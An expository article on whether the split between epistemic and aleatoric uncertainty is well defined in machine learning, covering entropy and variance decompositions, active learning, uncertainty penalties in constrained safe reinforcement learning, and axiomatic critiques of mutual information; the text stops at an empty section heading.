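# Whether the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is well defined

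## The two kinds of uncertainty and the agents that act on them

Machine learning researchers commonly divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain even if the forecaster knew the true probability of each possible outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. The division matters most to people who build systems that act on their own predictions, such as robots, because the two parts seem to call for different responses. Collecting more data may remove epistemic uncertainty, but it won't make the roll of a fair die predictable. Researchers disagree about whether the division is well defined and whether the usual formulas measure it.

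### Two coins

Suppose a laboratory has flipped one coin a million times and found it fair. A second coin, from a magician's drawer, has never been flipped and could favour heads or tails to any degree. A forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on the next flip of either coin, since nothing known about the magician's coin points to one side over the other. The forecaster still knows far more about the first coin.

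Two probabilities describe everything relevant about the fair coin: 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Together they form a first-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Describing the magician's coin requires a weight for every bias it might have, where "bias" means its true probability of heads. These weights form a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over first-order distributions. A forecaster with no reason to prefer any bias might spread the weight evenly from 0 to 1. The average bias is then 0.5, which gives the 50% forecast for heads.

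Entropy is a common measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a coin with probability p of heads, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for a two-headed coin. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. It is 1 bit for each of the two coins described earlier, so it does not distinguish between them.

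A single flip affects the forecasts for the two coins differently. If the magician's coin lands heads, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the weight on each possible bias by the probability of heads under that bias, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The revised distribution is called the posterior. If the weights were even at the start, one head raises the forecast of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. One more head from the laboratory's coin leaves its forecast unchanged.

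Suppose the magician's coin shows 5 heads in its first 10 flips and 500 in its first 1,000. The forecast is 50% at both points, as it was before the first flip. But the standard deviation of the second-order distribution falls from 0.29 before the first flip to 0.14 after 10 flips and 0.016 after 1,000. Ignorance about the coin's bias has nearly gone, yet the next flip is still as hard to predict. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction between the probability of heads, which data can settle, and the outcome of any future toss, which remains uncertain.

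The two coins also differ before any data arrive if the forecaster bets on more than one flip. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin. With the magician's coin, it is 1 in 11 if every bias is equally likely, because a single unknown bias governs all ten flips. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that an analyst who models it wrongly can miss the dependence. For example, ten beams from one batch of steel share an unknown quality, just as the ten flips share an unknown bias.

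A forecaster who does not know a coin's bias also does not know how much aleatoric uncertainty there is. If the coin is two-headed there is none, and if it is fair there is one bit. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a measure whose aleatoric part grows as a fair coin is flipped more times. They treat that part at any point as a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

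A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, where the coin has one. In principle the same procedure applies: compute a posterior over the weights and average the predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that this calculation can be done exactly only for the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate it. One common approximation uses an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The members' predictions are used in place of a second-order distribution. Imagine five networks that estimate a coin's chance of heads from a scan of its shape. For the laboratory's coin all five give 0.5. For the magician's coin they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both coins, but ensemble disagreement, any measure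 of how much the members' predictions differ, is zero for the laboratory's coin and large for the magician's.

### Where the words come from

*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) traces "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game. The distinction is about as old as the mathematics of probability. In *The Emergence of Probability*, Hacking (2006) dates the modern concept of probability to around 1660 and describes it as dual from the start, concerned with both degrees of belief and devices that produce stable long-run frequencies. The young Leibniz proposed grading legal proof on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the same decade John Graunt drew statistical inferences from London's records of deaths.

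The word "probability" is still ambiguous. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, gives the example of a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, which may mean that the meteorologists are 70% sure of rain or that rain fell on 70% of similar days in the past. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected the idea that the second kind of probability is objective, and declared that "probability does not exist" outside people's beliefs. Fowlie holds, more mildly, that randomness may well cause someone's uncertainty, but that the probability still describes that person's belief.

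Engineers adopted the two terms for practical reasons. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of a structure that fails when its load exceeds its strength. Strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both are normally distributed. The probability of failure is then about 0.27%, all of it due to variation in materials and loads. But an engineer seldom knows those averages exactly. If the true average strength is 45, the same formula gives about 1%. The failure probability is therefore itself uncertain, like the bias of the magician's coin. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer who analyses it.

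Others in engineering doubted that the distinction is so firm. A panel of the US National Research Council reviewed methods for estimating earthquake hazard, and its chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press) adds a third coin to the two above, a fair one that somebody has flipped and is hiding under a hand. The flip changes the uncertainty from entirely aleatory to entirely epistemic, but a rational bettor would accept the same odds before and after it.

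The terms reached machine learning from this engineering literature. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) find scattered uses from 2012 onwards and credit the breakthrough to work by Yarin Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017, including a paper by Kendall and Gal on computer vision. Kendall and Gal claimed that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not, which would appeal to anyone building a safe machine. The terms spread quickly, and in 2024 a new preprint with them in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*.

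### Agents with a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its designers often add a second number, the cost, which records harm, such as one unit for each collision or for each moment a robot's joint exceeds its permitted torque. The agent must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the accumulated cost within a limit C. This problem is usually formalized as a constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ while keeping the expected value of Σ γᵗ cₜ at or below C. Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is a number a little below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The limit applies to the expected cost,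 an average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

With a perfect model of its surroundings, the agent could simulate every plan and discard those that exceed the limit. In practice it learns the model from finite experience, and the model contains errors. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show why this is dangerous: a plan that respects the limit in the learned model can break it in the real environment. Their remedy has a form that recurs across the field. In place of the estimated cost of an action, the agent adds up

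estimated cost + κ × estimated uncertainty

and keeps that total within C. The second term is an uncertainty penalty, and the coefficient κ sets how cautious the agent is. If κ is too small, the penalty does not protect against the model's errors. If it is too large, the agent becomes too timid to explore, and there may be no policy left that meets the limit.

A delivery robot might have a cost limit of 10 per trip and a choice of two corridors, each with an estimated cost of 8. It has used one corridor for months, and its uncertainty there is 0.5. The other is new, with an uncertainty of 4. With κ equal to 1, the totals are 8.5 and 12, so the robot uses only the familiar corridor. If a few supervised trips reduce the uncertainty in the new corridor to 1, its total drops to 9 and the robot can use it too. This works only if the uncertainty term shrinks with experience. If the 4 reflected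 pedestrians who step out at random, further trips would not reduce it, and the robot would keep avoiding the corridor however well it came to know it.

Designers therefore want to separate a risky state from an unfamiliar one. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) built a small simulated maze in which three bridges cross a field of lava. The longest has walls and is safe. Another is shorter and has no walls, so it is dangerous for an agent that has not yet learned to steer. The shortest is exposed to random gusts that can blow the agent off. Practice makes the bridge without walls safer, but it doesn't make the gusts more predictable. Their planner penalizes actions where the predicted noise is high and favors them where the members of an ensemble disagree, so the agent avoids gusts and seeks out what it has yet to learn.

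The bonus for ignorance is the opposite of the penalty that Ma and colleagues apply. Both make sense, since the bonus helps the agent learn and the penalty helps keep it safe while it learns. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use both in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their agent explores optimistically in simulation. In the real world, it hands control to a conservative fallback policy whenever the cost so far, plus a penalized estimate of the cost to come, reaches the limit. They prove that the agent stays within its limit with high probability, on assumptions that include a learned model whose stated margins of error contain the truth.

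Such systems depend heavily on that last assumption, and their builders know it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists the reliability of its epistemic uncertainty estimates as the method's major limitation. If the wind's randomness were counted as epistemic uncertainty, a curious agent would keep returning to the windy bridge, and a cautious agent would keep avoiding it long after learning how strong the gusts are.

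### Three views of the split

Many practitioners hold that the standard formulas measure the split. These formulas treat the average entropy of the candidate predictions as the aleatoric part and the rest of the total entropy as the epistemic part. Critics such as Wimmer and colleagues, whose axioms ICLR Blogposts summarize, accept the distinction but argue that the formulas lack properties that any sound measure of ignorance must have. A third group, drawing on a paper by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, holds that the split exists only relative to a model, a source of data and a decision.

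The distinction depends partly on what counts as "more data". A thousand flips reveal the bias of the magician's coin, but full knowledge of a coin's physical state in mid-air might reveal how even the fair coin will land. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the same toss can count as aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) agree about dice but make an exception for radioactive decay, because under standard quantum mechanics there is nothing further to find out.

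Another question is whether training on outcomes can give a network a trustworthy second-order distribution, since nobody ever observes a coin's bias, only heads and tails. Experiments can test whether the two estimates respond separately to changes in noise and in the amount of data, and whether disagreement within an ensemble reflects ignorance, given that five networks trained on the same examples may all make the same mistake. For the agent with a budget, the dispute is about what its penalty term computes and whether a limit on expected cost justifies an extra penalty for either kind of uncertainty.

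## The view that entropy and mutual information measure the split

The standard formulas need only a list of candidate predictions, such as those of an ensemble, and a weight for each. Practitioners interpret the average entropy of these predictions, called the expected entropy, as aleatoric uncertainty. They interpret the rest of the total entropy, called the mutual information, as epistemic uncertainty. It grows as the predictions differ more from one another.

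Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reject this reading but clearly explain the reasoning behind it. Anyone who knew which candidate was correct would know the outcome probabilities, so the only remaining uncertainty would come from chance, and that candidate's entropy would measure it. Since nobody knows which candidate is correct, the formula averages the entropy over all of them.

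### Splitting the entropy

Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that candidate i gives to outcome y, and let wᵢ be the candidate's weight. The weights sum to one. The averaged prediction is p̄(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(y), where Σᵢ means a sum over candidates. The total uncertainty is

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y),

where Σ without a subscript means a sum over outcomes. Replacing the p̄(y) outside the logarithm with its definition gives

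H(p̄) = Σᵢ wᵢ [−Σ pᵢ(y) log p̄(y)].

The quantity −log p̄(y) is a measure of surprise: it is large when y happens and the forecaster thought y unlikely. The bracket is therefore the average surprise of someone who predicts p̄ when candidate i is in fact correct. Part of that surprise is unavoidable and part comes from using p̄ in place of pᵢ. To separate them, write

−log p̄(y) = −log pᵢ(y) + log [pᵢ(y) / p̄(y)].

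Averaging −log pᵢ(y) over the outcomes that candidate i predicts gives H(pᵢ), the surprise left for someone who knows pᵢ. Averaging the other term gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), which is the extra surprise from forecasting with p̄ when pᵢ is true. Adding up over the candidates gives the split:

H(p̄) = Σᵢ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information

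A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So the mutual information is zero exactly when all the candidates agree. The mutual information also can't exceed the total uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that if a model's averaged prediction is confident, its measured epistemic uncertainty must therefore be low, whether or not the confidence is justified.

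The mutual information has another form, which explains its name and much of its appeal. After outcome y, Bayes' rule changes the weight of candidate i from wᵢ to wᵢ pᵢ(y) / p̄(y). The ratio inside the logarithm above is thus the factor by which the candidate's weight grows or shrinks. Substituting the new weights for the ratio gives

mutual information = entropy of the weights now − expected entropy of the weights after the next outcome.

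In other words, it is how much the forecaster expects one more observation to reveal about which candidate is correct.

### Splitting the variance

For a numerical outcome, such as the torque on a robot's joint, practitioners often use variance in place of entropy. Suppose candidate i predicts an average of μᵢ with a variance of σᵢ². The average of the squared outcome under that candidate is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Across all candidates it is Σᵢ wᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²). Subtracting the square of the overall average, μ̄, leaves the total variance:

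total variance = Σᵢ wᵢ σᵢ² + [Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ² − μ̄²].

The bracket is the variance of the candidates' averages. Statisticians call this result the law of total variance. The average of the variances serves as the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the averages serves as the epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derived both splits for neural networks.

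An ensemble of M members makes either split easy to estimate, because every weight is 1/M:

- expected entropy ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)
- mutual information ≈ H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)
- aleatoric variance ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ σᵢ²
- epistemic variance ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Training a large network takes a lot of compute, so an ensemble usually has between five and ten members. Wimmer and colleagues consider an ensemble this small a coarse approximation of a full second-order distribution, especially for the epistemic part, because it will miss many of the less likely candidates.

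### Two ensembles with the same forecast

Suppose a robot is about to enter a corridor, and each member of an ensemble predicts the probability that the robot will violate a safety limit there. In ensemble A, every member predicts 0.5. In ensemble B, half of the members predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95. Both ensembles have an average prediction of 0.5, so both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

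Each member of A has an entropy of 1 bit, which equals the total, so the mutual information is 0. Each member of B has an entropy of 0.29 bits, whether it predicts 0.05 or 0.95, and the other 0.71 bits are mutual information. For the variance split, a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for each member of A and 0.0475 for each member of B. The predictions in B are each 0.45 from their average, so their variance is 0.45², or 0.2025.

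| Ensemble | Predictions | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Average variance | Variance of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | half 0.05, half 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

A supervised trip through the corridor would be of little use to the owner of ensemble A, because every member gave a violation the same probability and Bayes' rule would leave their weights unchanged whatever happened. For ensemble B, a violation raises the combined weight of the members that predicted 0.95 from one half to 0.95, and the forecast for the next trip rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. The mutual information falls from 0.71 to 0.17 bits, while the expected entropy stays at 0.29. A trip without a violation shifts the weights and the forecast by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and the mutual information falls just as far.

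The entropy and variance splits are closely related but give different shares. The epistemic part of ensemble B is 71% of the entropy and 81% of the variance. Smith and Gal expand the mutual information as a series and find that its leading term is proportional to the variance of the predicted probabilities. For B, the leading term is 0.58 bits, compared with the exact value of 0.71 bits. Smith and Gal suggest that this proportionality may explain why researchers who had used the variance as a rule of thumb got good results.

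### Choosing which data to collect

The use of mutual information in machine learning grew out of the problem of choosing which data to label. A hospital may have a million scans but can afford to have radiologists label only a few thousand. Active learning is the study of how to choose the inputs whose labels will improve a model most. Since the 1950s, statisticians had proposed picking the observation expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior most, but this was often too hard to compute. Choosing among 1,000 scans with ten possible labels each takes 10,000 trial updates of the posterior, and the entropy of a posterior over many parameters is hard to compute even once.

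Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the equality of the two forms of mutual information. For each input, they computed total entropy minus expected entropy, which requires only a single posterior and the entropies of predictions over a few labels. Their method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, selects inputs for which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual candidates are confident, as in ensemble B. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits them with introducing both the epistemic measure and the split that goes with it.

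A simpler rule is to ask for labels wherever the total entropy is highest. Houlsby and colleagues explain that this works when the noise is the same for every input, because the expected entropy is then constant and both rules select the same input. But in classification the noise usually varies, and the simpler rule can keep selecting inputs that are ambiguous by nature. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The total entropy is high, but the candidates all give nearly the same probabilities for the two digits, so the mutual information is low and another label would provide little information about which candidate is right.

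Depeweg and colleagues tested the two rules on networks that can represent complicated noise. In one problem, the outcome was a sine wave plus noise whose strength varied with the input, and the 750 training points lay mostly in three clusters. Mutual information was high in the gaps between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not identify the gaps. They then used each rule to select new data for 150 rounds and scored the resulting networks by the average log-probability they assigned to unseen outcomes, where higher is better. The networks scored −1.79 with mutual information and −1.92 with total entropy.

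Depeweg and colleagues also used a small simulated world in which an agent that crosses the top edge reappears at the bottom. Mutual information did better there by a wider margin, 1.18 to 0.57. It was highest in the top right corner, although the data were scarcest in the bottom right. They explain that the jump makes movement near the top harder to learn, so more data are needed there. A simple count of past visits would not have shown that need. On a third problem, where the outcome followed one of two curves at random, the rules performed about equally (−2.04 and −2.06) because the total entropy and the mutual information rose in the same places.

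### Networks that predict their own noise

Active learning needs only the mutual information. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, wanted both parts and obtained them from the variance split. One of their tasks was to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph. For every pixel, their network outputs a distance and a learned variance, meaning the noise level that the network predicts for its own output. Nobody has to tell the network how noisy each pixel is. In its basic form, the training loss for a pixel is

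(error)² / (2 × learned variance) + ½ log(learned variance).

A large learned variance makes an error add less to the loss but raises the logarithmic term. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the learned variance equals the squared error, so training pushes the network to predict the typical size of its errors.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. They ran each image through the network 50 times, with different units off each time, and treated the results like the predictions of 50 ensemble members. The variance among the 50 predicted distances was their estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the 50 learned variances was their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

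Kendall and Gal trained the network on a quarter, a half and all of a set of 400 images. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed, at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.49. When the network trained on all the images received indoor scenes from a different collection, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed at 0.46. A true split should produce this pattern. In a second task, labelling the objects in road scenes, unfamiliar indoor images raised the epistemic measure almost ninefold but also more than doubled the aleatoric measure, from 0.11 to 0.26. That is hard to reconcile with their general statement that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs.

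### Exploration when noise varies by state

Both splits remain in wide use. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split standard for active learning, detecting unfamiliar inputs and deciding when a model should decline to answer. In reinforcement learning, researchers use it to direct exploration. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), for example, holds that an agent must focus its exploration on epistemic uncertainty to trade off exploring against exploiting what it knows.

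Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to the agent's reward equal to the mutual information between the next observation and its model's parameters. They prove that the information gained from each new step shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so the bonus stops distorting the agent's original task. The proof assumes that the agent's prior does not rule out the true dynamics and that the noise has the same strength everywhere. A bonus for prediction error has no such guarantee, because random events never stop producing errors.

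Caron and colleagues also tested noise that varies by state, which their proof does not cover. They used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and made the car's movements noisier at high speed and near the valley floor. Agents that planned ahead solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with the mutual-information bonus and in 8 of 20 with total entropy as the bonus. When the noise was constant, the figures were 17 and 10. Planning also mattered, since with constant noise an agent that received the mutual-information bonus but did not plan ahead never reached the goal.

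Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, write the two measures as cases of one formula, which applies a function to the averaged prediction and subtracts the function's average over the candidates. If the function is entropy, the result is the mutual information. If it is minus the square of the predicted mean, the result is the epistemic variance. When their agent is uncertain, it gives more weight to this quantity and less to its estimated reward, because early reward estimates are unreliable. They prove that the agent learns at close to the best possible rate. The basic proof uses a simpler stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, one over the square root of the number of visits. Their extension to Bayesian agents requires the chosen measure to shrink at the same rate as this stand-in.

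For some purposes the choice between the two measures matters. Many agents store past experiences and train on them again, usually favoring those with large prediction errors. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, note that this favors noisy experiences from which there is little left to learn. They rank experiences by

½ log(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance),

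which is the mutual information between an observation and an unknown average when both the noise and the agent's beliefs are normally distributed. If the epistemic variance is 1, an observation with a noise variance of 1 is worth 0.5 bits, and one with a noise variance of 9 is worth only 0.08. The epistemic variance is the same in both cases, but the noisier observation reveals less. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues report that ranking by their epistemic estimate alone worked poorly in practice. On 57 Atari games, their rule achieved a higher median score than an otherwise identical agent that ranked by prediction error.

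They also divide the variance differently. Their ensemble members predict quantiles, the values below which given fractions of outcomes fall, and part of the epistemic estimate comes from comparing members quantile by quantile. Suppose one member predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability and another predicts −3 or 3. Under the law of total variance, all 5 units of variance are aleatoric, because both members have an average of 0. Under the quantile comparison, 4 units are aleatoric and 1 is epistemic, because the members disagree about the spread. Both divisions always add up to the total variance, so the choice between them has to depend on what the designer wants to know.

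### Beliefs and the world

The case for the entropy split is strongest when the aim is to choose data. The equation is a theorem, and even critics such as Wimmer and colleagues do not dispute it. Given a prior and a model, the mutual information is how much an agent using Bayes' rule should expect to learn from an observation.

But the theorem is about the agent's beliefs, and it holds for any list of probabilities, even a badly mistaken one. Suppose the true probability of a violation in the corridor is 0.9. Ensemble A's estimated epistemic uncertainty is still zero, because its members agree. Its estimated aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, but the true figure is 0.47 bits.

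Exact Bayesian reasoning does not remove the gap. For the magician's coin, with every bias equally likely, the expected entropy before the first flip is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits, whatever the coin's true bias. Wimmer and colleagues describe the expected entropy as the learner's current best guess of the aleatoric uncertainty, and point out that it can be higher or lower than the true value. They add that a forecaster who knew that every bias was equally common, perhaps from studying the factory, would get the same numbers as one who knew nothing and weighted every bias equally by default.

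A defender can reply that any usable measure must start from beliefs, since nobody has direct access to the true probabilities. This is reasonable if the beliefs come from a sound model and a correct calculation. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split depends on the model, and call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

The measured split can also be wrong because the posterior has to be approximated. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that serves as the reference for small networks. One setting of their own method gave a split similar to the reference, and other settings did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, for the same kind of network, a common approximation fit the training data well but divided the uncertainty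 inaccurately, so a good fit doesn't show that the split is right.

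## The view that the split is real but these measures get it wrong

Better models and approximations would remove some of the errors above. Wimmer and colleagues accept the split but argue, more fundamentally, that the standard formulas measure it badly even when the second-order distribution is exact. They list properties that any sound measure should have and check the formulas against them.

### Six required properties

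Let Q be a second-order distribution, or a "belief" for short. Write TU(Q), AU(Q) and EU(Q) for the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that a measure assigns to it. Wimmer and colleagues propose six axioms:

- A0: TU(Q), AU(Q) and EU(Q) are never negative.
- A1: EU(Q) = 0 if Q puts all its weight on one candidate.
- A2: EU(Q) and TU(Q) are highest when Q is uniform, with its weight spread evenly over all possible candidates.
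- A3: If Q′ is a mean-preserving spread of Q, then EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) and TU(Q′) ≥ TU(Q). A strict version has > in place of ≥.
- A4: If Q′ is Q shifted towards equal probabilities for all outcomes, then AU(Q′) ≥ AU(Q) and TU(Q′) ≥ TU(Q), again with a strict version.
- A5: If Q′ is Q shifted in any direction without a change of shape, then EU(Q′) = EU(Q).

A mean-preserving spread moves weight outwards without changing the average. For example, it can replace a candidate probability of 0.5 with 0.3 and 0.7, each with half the original weight. If Θ is a random candidate from Q, the spread produces Θ′ = Θ + Z, where the noise Z averages zero for every value of Θ.

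A2 rests on Laplace's principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favor any candidate should weight them all equally. The uniform belief is therefore a natural way to represent complete ignorance. A3 is based on the idea that a wider spread means less knowledge. A5 is based on the idea that epistemic uncertainty should depend on how precisely a forecaster knows a probability, not on what that probability is.

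### Four beliefs about a coin

Four beliefs about a coin's probability of heads are enough to make the case against the formulas. The first is uniform from 0 to 1 and suits the magician's coin. The second, the two-point belief, puts half its weight on "certainly heads" and half on "certainly tails", as if the coin had two identical faces and nobody had looked at them. The other two are uniform over narrower intervals. Entropies are in bits.

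| Belief about the probability of heads | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The 0.72 in the first row comes from an integral. The average of −p ln p over all p from 0 to 1 is 1/4, and so is the average of −(1 − p) ln(1 − p). Their sum is half a nat, or about 0.72 bits.

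Wimmer and colleagues find this row hard to accept. A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin should have mostly epistemic uncertainty, yet the formulas class almost three quarters of the uncertainty as aleatoric. They object more strongly to the second row. Someone who holds the two-point belief knows a great deal about the coin, namely that it always lands the same way, yet the mutual information is the highest possible. The total entropy is the same for both beliefs because it depends only on the average probability of heads.

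The last two rows concern A5. Both intervals are 0.4 wide, so the forecaster knows the probability equally precisely in each case, but the mutual information differs. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 and 0.08, but the second figure is too high. The formula gives 0.043 for the interval from 0.45 to 0.85, and about 0.08 only for a wider one, from 0.45 to 0.95. Their point still holds, because shifting the interval to the edge, from 0.6 to 1, raises the mutual information to 0.068.

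### Conflict or ignorance

Mutual information is the average divergence of the candidates from their mean. In the two-point belief, both candidates are as far as possible from the mean of 0.5. The uniform belief also gives weight to values such as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which lower the average because they are close to the mean. Wimmer and colleagues therefore object that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses, while epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance.

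A defender can answer that the quantity is about the next outcome. Under the two-point belief, learning the coin's true bias would settle the next flip, so the full bit of uncertainty comes from not knowing the bias. Under the uniform belief, the true bias might be 0.4 or 0.6, which would leave the flip hard to predict, and on average 0.72 bits of uncertainty would remain after learning it. If epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty due to not knowing the true outcome probabilities, then the two-point belief has as much of it as is possible for a single flip.

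*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the critics, adds an axiom that fits this answer. It requires aleatoric uncertainty to be zero for any belief whose candidates each give one outcome probability 1. The two-point belief is of this kind, so any uncertainty it contains must be epistemic.

Still, the critics are right that the two-point belief involves less ignorance of one sort, as the same formula shows when applied to a series of flips. Under the two-point belief, the first flip reveals the bias, so any number of flips reveals exactly 1 bit about it. Under the uniform belief, one flip reveals 0.28 bits about the bias on average, ten flips 1.23 bits and a thousand flips about 4.4 bits. With seven or more flips, the uniform belief has the higher mutual information. The total entropies also differ. For ten flips, they are 1 bit under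 the two-point belief and 8.4 bits under the uniform one. Much of the dispute therefore comes from judging knowledge of the bias by its effect on one flip. The two beliefs are equivalent for a bet on one flip, so a total for that flip can reasonably treat them alike.

### Two axioms that exclude each other

The two-point belief also creates a problem for the axioms. We can get it from the uniform belief by splitting the weight on each candidate probability p, moving a share p to "certainly heads" and 1 − p to "certainly tails". Each split has an average of p, so the change is a mean-preserving spread. In total, half the weight ends up on each extreme, which is the two-point belief.

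The strict version of A3 therefore requires the two-point belief to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one. Under A2, no belief can have more than the uniform one, so no measure can satisfy both. The same construction works for any number of outcomes.

The weak version of A3 allows other beliefs to tie with the uniform belief. One could cap the variance of the probability at 1/12, its value for the uniform belief. For a coin, this measure satisfies A2, A5 and weak A3. But it gives the same score to the uniform belief, the two-point belief and every belief whose variance lies between theirs, so it cannot capture the difference the critics care about.

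ICLR Blogposts present the dispute as one between defining epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree and defining it by how many of them there are. They take the axioms to support counting, but the axioms conflict with it. Counting would put the epistemic uncertainty of the two-point belief near zero, because only two models remain, while even weak A3 requires it to be at least as high as that of the uniform belief. Counting the remaining models is coherent, but it would need a different set of axioms. ICLR Blogposts also describe a third definition, based on how much training data lies near the input, under which the two-point belief is neither extreme nor special.

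Mutual information satisfies even the strict version of A3. A mean-preserving spread doesn't change the averaged prediction, so the total entropy stays the same. The expected entropy falls because entropy is strictly concave, so the entropy of an average is higher than the average of the entropies. For example, replacing a candidate of 0.5 with 0.3 and 0.7 lowers the average entropy from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, and the mutual information rises by the same 0.12 bits.

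Wimmer and colleagues claim in Proposition 4 of their preprint that mutual information can fall under a mean-preserving spread. Their example goes from equal weight on 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief, which isn't a mean-preserving spread because the average moves from 0.7 to 0.5. The mutual information also rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Sale and colleagues, who include four of the preprint's five authors, write in a footnote that the claim "seems to be incorrect", and they prove that mutual information never falls under such a spread. In the slides for their conference talk, Wimmer and colleagues use A2 and A5 as their examples of paradox and make no such claim about A3.

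Other papers have nevertheless repeated the mistake. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, count it as an advantage of their own measure, and Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, list it among their reasons for preferring variance.

Total entropy fails the strict version of A3, as Wimmer and colleagues say, because it depends only on a belief's average. Mutual information fails A2 and A5. Any measure that always rises with spread must fail A2, so the failure of A5 is the more serious objection.

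### Class-wise variance and its price

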